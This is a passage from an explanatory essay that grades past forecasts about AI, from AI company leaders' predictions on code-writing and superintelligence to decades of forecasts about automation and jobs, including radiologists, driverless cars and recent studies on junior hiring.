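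*My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025), a critical response to AI 2027, predicts that by the end of 2027 AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving" and nothing particularly scary will have happened. Both predictions contradict the scenario, but they are harder to grade than a prediction of a benchmark score. METR estimates that AI is already speeding up Anthropic's research, which could count as meaningful self-improvement or as human researchers using a better tool.

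### Predictions by company leaders

The heads of AI companies have better information than most forecasters but also more reason to sound optimistic. In March 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months (by September 2025 at the latest) and essentially all of it within twelve (by March 2026).

He was wrong by a wide margin for the industry as a whole. Intelligibberish's *AI Predictions Six Months Later* (2026), a blog review, compares his claim with figures of over 30% of new code at Google and 20% to 30% at Microsoft. Both companies sell their own AI tools, so the average elsewhere was probably no higher.

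Anthropic's own figures are much closer to the prediction. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) puts Claude's share of the code the company merged in May at over 80%. That was 14 months after Amodei spoke, and the figure still doesn't establish the 90% he had expected within six months. Even so, his prediction was a better forecast of the trend among the most enthusiastic users than the industry figures suggest. The percentages also measure code rather than effort, so a programmer who spends the day specifying and checking a program may still have done much of the work.

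Elon Musk predicted in 2024 that AI would be smarter than any single human by the end of 2025. In January 2026 he said it would probably happen by the end of that year. OpenAI's Sam Altman did better when he told investors that GPT-5 would come out in summer 2025, which it did in August. But predicting his own company's product launch, which he could influence, required much less foresight.

Anthropic has also forecast "powerful AI", roughly a system more capable than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, by late 2026 or early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives the company some credit for making a prediction at all, but criticizes the lack of intermediate predictions and concludes that the forecast is unlikely to come true. Intermediate predictions would have let outsiders check early whether Anthropic was on course. AI 2027 included them,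 so its critics could start grading it in its first year.

### What self-grading changes

People who grade their own forecasts know what they meant, which can help when the wording is ambiguous, but they also benefit from a good score. Kurzweil read his own wording generously and gave himself about twice the score that outside volunteers gave him.

Scores can also depend on how much credit a partial success gets. The *State of AI Report*, an annual review led by the investor Nathan Benaich, ends with predictions for the next twelve months. Of the 69 predictions due for grading so far, 33 were hits, 13 were partial and 23 were misses. The success rate is 48% if only hits count, 57% if partial hits get half a point and 67% if they count in full. The same three rules give 54%, 67% and 80% for the first years of Kokotajlo's 2021 story. These rates aren't a fair way to rank the two, because the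 report makes separate predictions for the coming year, while Kokotajlo's is a continuous story covering several years.

Graders can also start from different lists of claims. Forecasters who pick out their own claims after the event may overlook the embarrassing ones or count one success as several. Outside graders can make similar mistakes, although they have less reason to favour one side. The grader of Kokotajlo's story also searched the text with an AI model, o3-mini, which found two predictions the grader had missed.

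Some predictions are easier than others, and this is the hardest problem to correct when scoring them. The AI Futures Project acknowledged that one passage in AI 2027, about how companies write down rules for their models' behaviour, was already true when the scenario came out. Counting it as a successful prediction would improve the forecast's score without showing foresight. Difficulty is also easy to misjudge afterwards. Chatbots seemed inevitable after ChatGPT, but few people had described their rise as clearly as Kokotajlo did in 2021.

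The outside grader of his story tried to allow for this by multiplying a correctness score from 0 to 2 by a difficulty score from 1 to 5. Kokotajlo averaged 3.37, compared with 2.50 for the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov in an earlier review, though Asimov's predictions looked an average of 36 years ahead. Under this formula, a very difficult prediction judged ambiguous scores 5, while an entirely correct prediction that matched expert consensus scores only 4, so someone who makes many bold, vague predictions could score well.

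A favourable self-grade is more convincing if the forecaster fixed the rules and the odds beforehand. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) covers ten predictions that the forecaster had assigned probabilities and reviewed in August. The forecaster had given an 80% chance that AI would not play Pokémon or a similar game as well as a typical ten-year-old by the end of the year. In June, an Anthropic model finished one of the games in about 50 hours, and the forecaster marked the prediction as apparently false. A false prediction at 80% has a Brier penalty of 0.64, regardless of how the forecaster explains the error.

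The same forecaster delegated much of the scoring to AI models from Anthropic and OpenAI. This could make outside grading much cheaper, but the earlier test with o3-mini was discouraging. The model had no web access, and its correctness scores differed from the human grader's by an average of 0.75 on the two-point scale. It also judged a prediction about 2030, even though that year had not yet arrived.

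## Forecasts of jobs and other social effects

In 2025 Amodei also warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. A year later Altman said he had expected more displacement by then than had occurred. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) mentions both remarks as examples of how much even the heads of the leading AI companies disagree.

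Jobs are harder to forecast than benchmark scores. The machine has to be able to do the work (capability), and employers have to start using it (adoption). Even then, a machine that does some of the tasks in a job may not reduce the number of people employed, because cheaper output can attract more customers. If the machine saves a share *s* of the labour needed for each unit of output, and output grows by a factor *g*, then:

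new employment ÷ old employment = (1 − s) × g

Cash machines let banks run branches with fewer tellers. According to the economist James Bessen, the average American urban branch employed about 20 tellers in 1988 and 13 in 2004, a 35% drop. This made branches cheaper to run, so banks increased the number of urban branches by 43%. Together, these changes imply that the number of tellers in urban branches fell by only about 7%.

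### The Triple Revolution and The End of Work

In March 1964 a committee that included the chemist Linus Pauling and the economist Gunnar Myrdal sent President Lyndon Johnson a memorandum about "cybernation", its word for combining computers with self-regulating machines. The committee argued that production would need less and less human labour and that a permanent jobless class was already forming, and it wanted the government to guarantee everyone an income (Ad Hoc Committee on the Triple Revolution, 1964).

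The committee refused to say how fast this would happen, but some of its claims are specific enough to check. Unemployment had been at or above 5.5% so far in the 1960s, and the committee thought it would get harder every year to create enough demand to reduce it. The rate fell to 3.8% in 1966 and 3.5% in 1969. The committee also wrote that if cybernation spread through services as many authorities expected, private employers would create no significant number of jobs in the coming years. Private employers added more than nine million jobs by 1969. The committee expected productivity to grow even faster, but its growth slowed sharply in the 1970s.

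The committee was more accurate about the growth needed to reduce unemployment than about what caused it. It estimated that national output had to grow by $30 billion a year to keep unemployment from rising, and by another $40–60 billion to bring it down to an acceptable level, for a total of $100–120 billion over two years. Output grew by about $130 billion between 1964 and 1966, before adjusting for inflation, and unemployment fell. A large tax cut and the Vietnam War supplied much of the demand, and the war also took many young men out of the job market, so this is not a clean test. Still, higher spending could cure the unemployment that the committee had blamed on machines.

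The 1964 memorandum also overestimated what machines could do, which led to its mistake about jobs. It repeats a claim by the Secretary of Labor that new machines had, on average, skills equivalent to a high-school diploma, but no machine at the time could hold a conversation or find its way around a building. In 1960 Simon had been even more optimistic about what machines could do, but he forecast employment better because he expected people to keep working.

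Johnson had proposed a commission on automation in a letter to Congress dated 9 March, two weeks before the committee wrote to him. The commission concluded in *Technology and the American Economy* (1966) that technology eliminates jobs but not work, and that unemployment depends mainly on total demand. This was much closer to what happened over the next few decades.

In *The End of Work* (1995), Jeremy Rifkin made an argument similar to the committee's. He wrote that machines could replace more than 90 million of the 124 million jobs in the United States, and he expected most paid work in industrial countries to disappear within a century. By 2025, more than 160 million people in the country had jobs. That doesn't disprove either claim, because the first was about what machines could do and the second runs until about 2095.

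Rifkin repeated a consulting firm's estimate that American banks would eliminate 30% to 40% of their jobs, nearly 700,000 in all, within seven years. Banks employed about as many people in 2002 as in 1995. Computers could already do much of the clerical work, and banks did buy them, so the error was mostly in assuming that automating tasks would eliminate the jobs that included them. Rifkin was more accurate about factories. American manufacturing lost about a third of its jobs between 1995 and 2010, although competition from imports caused part of the loss.

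### Tasks that follow rules

Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003), in *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, asked which tasks computers replace, instead of which jobs. They argued that computers can take over "routine" tasks, meaning those whose rules a programmer can write down, such as bookkeeping or repetitive assembly. Computers would help people with non-routine analysis and communication, such as medical diagnosis, legal writing and managing others, but make little difference to non-routine physical work such as cleaning or driving a truck.

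To test this, they combined official descriptions of each occupation with American employment data from 1960 to 1998. Industries that adopted computers faster had moved further away from routine tasks. Their model could explain about 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998. It explained the past well, and many people used it as a guide to which jobs would be safe.

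Autor, Levy and Murnane's paper had a serious weakness as a guide to the future because it assumed that someone had to write the rules a computer follows. Its examples of tasks that nobody could reduce to rules included driving through city traffic and reading the handwriting on a cheque. Nobody could write those rules, but banks had already been using a neural network to read cheques for years. The three economists clearly overlooked machine learning that was already in commercial use, though this isn't exactly a failed prediction, because they were describing the limits of computers "at present".

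### How Frey and Osborne got 47%

*The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013) started from machine learning and estimated how likely it was that each of 702 occupations could be automated. It reported that about 47% of American employment was at risk.

Frey and Osborne began with a workshop in Oxford, where machine-learning researchers read descriptions of 70 occupations and judged whether existing technology could do all of the tasks, given enough data. The researchers labelled only the occupations they were most confident about. Frey and Osborne then described every occupation by nine characteristics that they thought made automation difficult, such as manual dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. They used a statistical model, a Gaussian process classifier, to relate those characteristics to the 70 labels and estimate the probability that each of the 702 occupations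 could be automated.

The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability of automation above 70%, so workers in an occupation at 69% were not counted at all. Another 19% of workers were in occupations between 30% and 70%. A cut-off of 30% would therefore have produced a figure of 66% from the same calculations.

| Occupation | Probability |
|---|---|
| Technical writers | 89% |
| Construction labourers | 88% |
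| Heavy-truck drivers | 79% |
| Computer programmers | 48% |
| Interpreters and translators | 38% |
| Developers of application software | 4.2% |
| Writers and authors | 3.8% |

Newspapers often reported that 47% of jobs would disappear within 20 years. Frey and Osborne had written that the occupations behind this figure were potentially automatable over an unspecified number of years, "perhaps a decade or two", and that they were not trying to estimate how many jobs would be lost. The figure estimates exposure to automation, so rising employment since 2013 doesn't refute it. The number of heavy-truck drivers in the United States, for example, grew from about 1.6 million in 2013 to about 2.1 million in 2024. This growth contradicts the newspaper reports, but testing Frey and Osborne's claim requires knowing whether a machine could have done the driving.

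There are stronger criticisms of Frey and Osborne's estimate. People with the same job title do different things, and most do at least some tasks that are hard to automate. Arntz, Gregory and Zierahn (2016), in a paper for the OECD, used survey data on what individual workers do and estimated that only about 9% of American workers were in highly automatable jobs. Frey and Osborne's method also depended on 70 judgements about technology made at a workshop in 2013, and the statistics could not correct any that were wrong. Their model reproduced these judgements quite well, but this only showed that the judgements were consistent with each other.

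### Radiologists

Hinton said at a conference in Toronto in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists, because it was obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years. He added that it might take ten.

Radiologists are still in demand. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had 55% more radiologists than in 2016, and that American hospitals were offering a record number of radiology training places. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images. He said he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

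AI became very good at some of this work. In a Swedish trial of about 80,000 women, breast screening with AI support found at least as many cancers as the usual method, in which two radiologists read each scan, and cut the reading work by 44%. But a program that reads mammograms can't read every kind of scan, so Hinton's five-year forecast was wrong even about what AI could do. Hospitals were also slow to adopt the programs they could buy, partly because someone has to take legal responsibility for a diagnosis.

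Hinton's advice about training would have been risky even if he had been right about images. In one study of three hospitals, radiologists spent only about 36% of their time interpreting images, and much of the rest on procedures, teaching and talking to other doctors. If AI took over all the interpretation, the same staff could handle about 1.56 times as many patients (1 divided by 0.64). Employment would fall only if demand for scans grew by less than 56%, and demand has been rising for decades. Hinton's forecast failed at all three stages, though he seems to have considered the step from task to job least.

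### Driverless cars

In 2012 Sergey Brin, one of Google's founders, said that ordinary people would be able to experience driverless cars within five years. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel or pedals in commercial service by 2021, and the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft predicted that most of its rides would be in autonomous cars within five years. Musk said in April 2019 that more than a million Tesla robotaxis would be on the road in 2020.

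Brin's forecast came closest. Waymo, which grew out of Google's project, opened a service with no one in the driver's seat to the public near Phoenix in October 2020, three years later than he predicted. That is too late under Mullins's rule, which would have allowed a delay of 18 months. Ford closed its self-driving venture in 2022, and Lyft sold its own in 2021. Tesla started a small robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with an employee in each car.

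By early 2026 Waymo was running paid driverless services in at least six American cities, and Baidu had similar services in China. Waymo provided about 14 million trips in 2025, but Uber's drivers and couriers completed more than 11 billion trips and deliveries worldwide in 2024, around 800 times as many. The forecasts of a quick transformation were wrong, as Brooks had predicted, but so was the view that driverless taxis would never work.

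Driverless cars missed the early predicted dates because they weren't capable enough. A car that can handle 99% of situations still needs a driver for the other 1%, and those took much longer to solve than the first demonstrations suggested. Since 2020, adoption has been the bigger obstacle. Each new city requires testing, permission and a fleet of expensive cars, and one bad accident can undo years of work. After a car from General Motors' subsidiary Cruise dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in 2023, California suspended its permit, and General Motors gave up on robotaxis the following year. With so few cars in service, nobody can yet say much about how many drivers will lose their jobs.

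### Young workers in exposed jobs

Office workers need only an internet connection to use a language model, so these models spread much faster than driverless cars and are therefore a better test of what adoption does to jobs. The most prominent evidence comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from the payroll company ADP covering between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning the extent to which a language model could do or speed up their tasks.

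They found no sign of widespread job losses. Employment in the most exposed group grew by about 4% between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, compared with about 6% overall. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed jobs is therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other jobs (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Older workers show no comparable gap.

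The gap comes from companies hiring fewer young people, not from dismissals. It is concentrated in occupations where people mostly use Anthropic's Claude to do tasks for them, and young people's employment did not show the same decline where people mostly use Claude to help with their own work. This is consistent with AI replacing junior work, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues say they have not measured a causal effect.

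Three of their own results weaken the case. Exposed occupations tend to employ more graduates, and allowing for this cuts the estimated decline in the most exposed group from 18 to 9 percentage points. The gap between exposed and other occupations was also changing well before ChatGPT. It moved about 13 points in favour of exposed jobs early in the pandemic and has since moved about 30 points against them, so nearly half of the fall only reversed an earlier gain. ADP's customers are also not typical employers. Between 2022 and 2024, the payroll data show a gap of 13.2 points between the most and least exposed groups, while a large government survey shows a gap of 2.2 points, which could easily be due to chance.

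### Remote work as a rival explanation

The jobs most exposed to AI are also the easiest to do from home. In *The Broken Ladder*, Lambert and Schindler (2026) argue that remote work has contributed substantially to the decline in junior hiring, and more than AI has. Beginners need supervision and learn from the people around them, so they are worth less to an employer whose experienced staff work from home.

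Lambert and Schindler used 243 million records of new hires and 407 million job advertisements from the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia, covering 2017 to 2025. Taken separately, exposure to AI and suitability for remote work each predicted a fall of around five percentage points in the junior share of new hires. When they analysed both together, the effect of remote work remained but the effect of AI mostly disappeared. They also found that firms and regions that had actually offered more remote work in 2021 and 2022 later hired fewer juniors.

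The two are hard to separate because occupations rank similarly on both measures (a correlation of 0.77). Such a calculation tends to attribute the effects of both to the measure with less error. Lambert and Schindler used simulations to check this and concluded that the AI measure would have to contain an implausible amount of error to explain their result.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same remote-work measure to the payroll data, and the decline for the most exposed young workers shrank only from about 18 points to 15. They then replicated Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found an effect of AI exposure. The difference in results may come from the data, since Lambert and Schindler relied on online profiles and advertisements and defined juniors by position instead of age.

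Neither remote work nor AI explains the fall in junior hiring by itself. The fall started in early 2022, as Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* points out, and ChatGPT wasn't released until November of that year. But young people's employment also grew more slowly in AI-exposed jobs that people can't do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist, which is hard to explain by remote work. The two may also reinforce each other, because companies can often give a language model the tasks that junior employees can do from home on a computer.

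Temple University's *New Temple study suggests remote work not AI may be hurting young* (2026) describes a working paper by the economist Joshua Mask that also points to remote work and finds no consistent harm from AI exposure. If remote work is the main cause, people who predicted that AI would hurt junior office jobs by now correctly identified which workers would be affected but were wrong about why.

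### Graduates and other countries

Fairlie and Wu looked at unemployment instead of employment. They used the main American labour survey to track people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and had left education. They compared the summer of 2026 with earlier summers because new graduates always push the unemployment rate up in June. Infobae's *El desempleo de los graduados universitarios en EE. UU. no empeora* (2026) gives the rates as 6.3% in 2022, 7.8% in 2024 and 7.3% in 2026. The rate had not risen significantly relative to the rates for older graduates or for young people without degrees.

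Larry Fink, the head of the investment company BlackRock, said he was worried that the graduates of 2026 could face the highest unemployment in years, but unemployment among graduates was lower than it had been two years earlier.

The 1964 committee complained that official unemployment figures leave out people who want a job but have stopped looking. Fairlie and Wu included these people, which raised the graduates' unemployment rate by nearly two percentage points, but they still found no significant increase in 2026.

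These results don't necessarily contradict the payroll study. A graduate who can't find work as a programmer may take a job in a shop, which would reduce employment in exposed occupations without changing unemployment. The Economic Policy Institute's *Class of 2026* notes that the share of recent graduates in jobs that don't require a degree has risen only slightly in three years, so this can't be happening on a very large scale. The survey also includes few people in such a narrow group, so it could miss a modest effect. Fairlie and Wu warn that graduates in 2027 and later may fare worse if companies keep increasing their use of AI.

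Evidence from other countries is just as mixed, and the German data resemble the American payroll data. ABC Color's *Los jóvenes, los primeros en notar el impacto de la IA* (2026) reports findings from the ifo Institute, a German research centre, that full-time employment of people aged 20 to 24 in the most exposed occupations fell by 14% between mid-2022 and early 2026. Total employment rose by 1.8% in those occupations and fell by 6.4% in the least exposed ones. A forecast that exposed occupations would shrink first would therefore have been right about young workers but wrong about total employment.

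The pattern is hard to see across the European Union, where the share of newly hired young people going into occupations that use AI heavily rose from 27.7% in 2019 to 30.3% in 2025, according to findings from the EU agency Eurofound reported in Infobae's *Cómo puede afectar la inteligencia artificial a los empleos de entrada* (2026). Head Topics' *StatCan study finds little evidence AI is driving youth hiring decline* reports that in Canada, hiring of young people has fallen more in jobs with little exposure to AI (from 4% to 3.3%) than in those most open to replacement (from 3.2% to 3%). Hiring in programming jobs fell from 2.5% to 1.9%, but it had been above 5% during the pandemic, when companies may have hired too many people.

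French vacancies suggest that experienced workers may be affected too. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) reports on an index from the credit insurer Coface, which shows that vacancies since ChatGPT's launch have grown 12.4% less for every additional ten percentage points of exposure. The shortfall is about as large for jobs that need more than four years' experience as for entry-level jobs. This could be consistent with the American results, because experienced workers can keep their jobs while companies advertise fewer new ones. Like the other studies, the index does not establish that AI was the cause.

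### Did anyone foresee the effect on writing and programming?

People often say forecasters expected robots to replace manual workers first and were surprised when AI started with writers and programmers. There is some evidence that AI affected these occupations early. *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI* (2026) cites research that found freelance job postings for writing and programming fell by about 21%.

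The older texts partly support the claim that AI's effects on jobs came as a surprise. The 1964 committee thought the least educated were most at risk and recommended teaching as a source of new jobs. Autor, Levy and Murnane listed legal writing among the tasks that computers would assist. Frey and Osborne gave construction labourers an 88% chance of being automatable, and writers and authors 3.8%. In the exposure rankings that Lambert and Schindler use, software developers are now near the top and construction labourers near the bottom, which almost reverses Frey and Osborne's order for those two occupations.

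But Frey and Osborne didn't consider all writing and programming safe. They gave technical writers an 89% probability of automation and computer programmers 48%. Their distinction between programmers, who mostly turn other people's designs into code, and developers, who also decide what to build, has held up fairly well so far. The Washington Post reported in 2025 that the number of American programmers had fallen by more than a quarter in two years, while the number of developers had hardly changed. AI researchers surveyed in 2016 expected AI to write good Python code within about a decade, which was only a little too cautious.

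By the late 2010s some economists had the broad pattern right. In 2019 researchers at the Brookings Institution, a think tank, concluded that better-paid and better-educated workers were the most exposed to AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues repeated their analysis with exposure measures published in 2018 and 2021, before ChatGPT, and found much the same decline among young workers. So economists had identified most of the exposed occupations in advance, although none of these measures showed when the effects would begin or that they would fall mainly on people looking for a first job.

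In 1960, Simon wrote that programming was more likely to become extinct as an occupation than to become all-powerful, because computers would learn to program themselves. He expected this to happen within about 25 years. Instead, programming became one of the fastest-growing professions of the next six decades.
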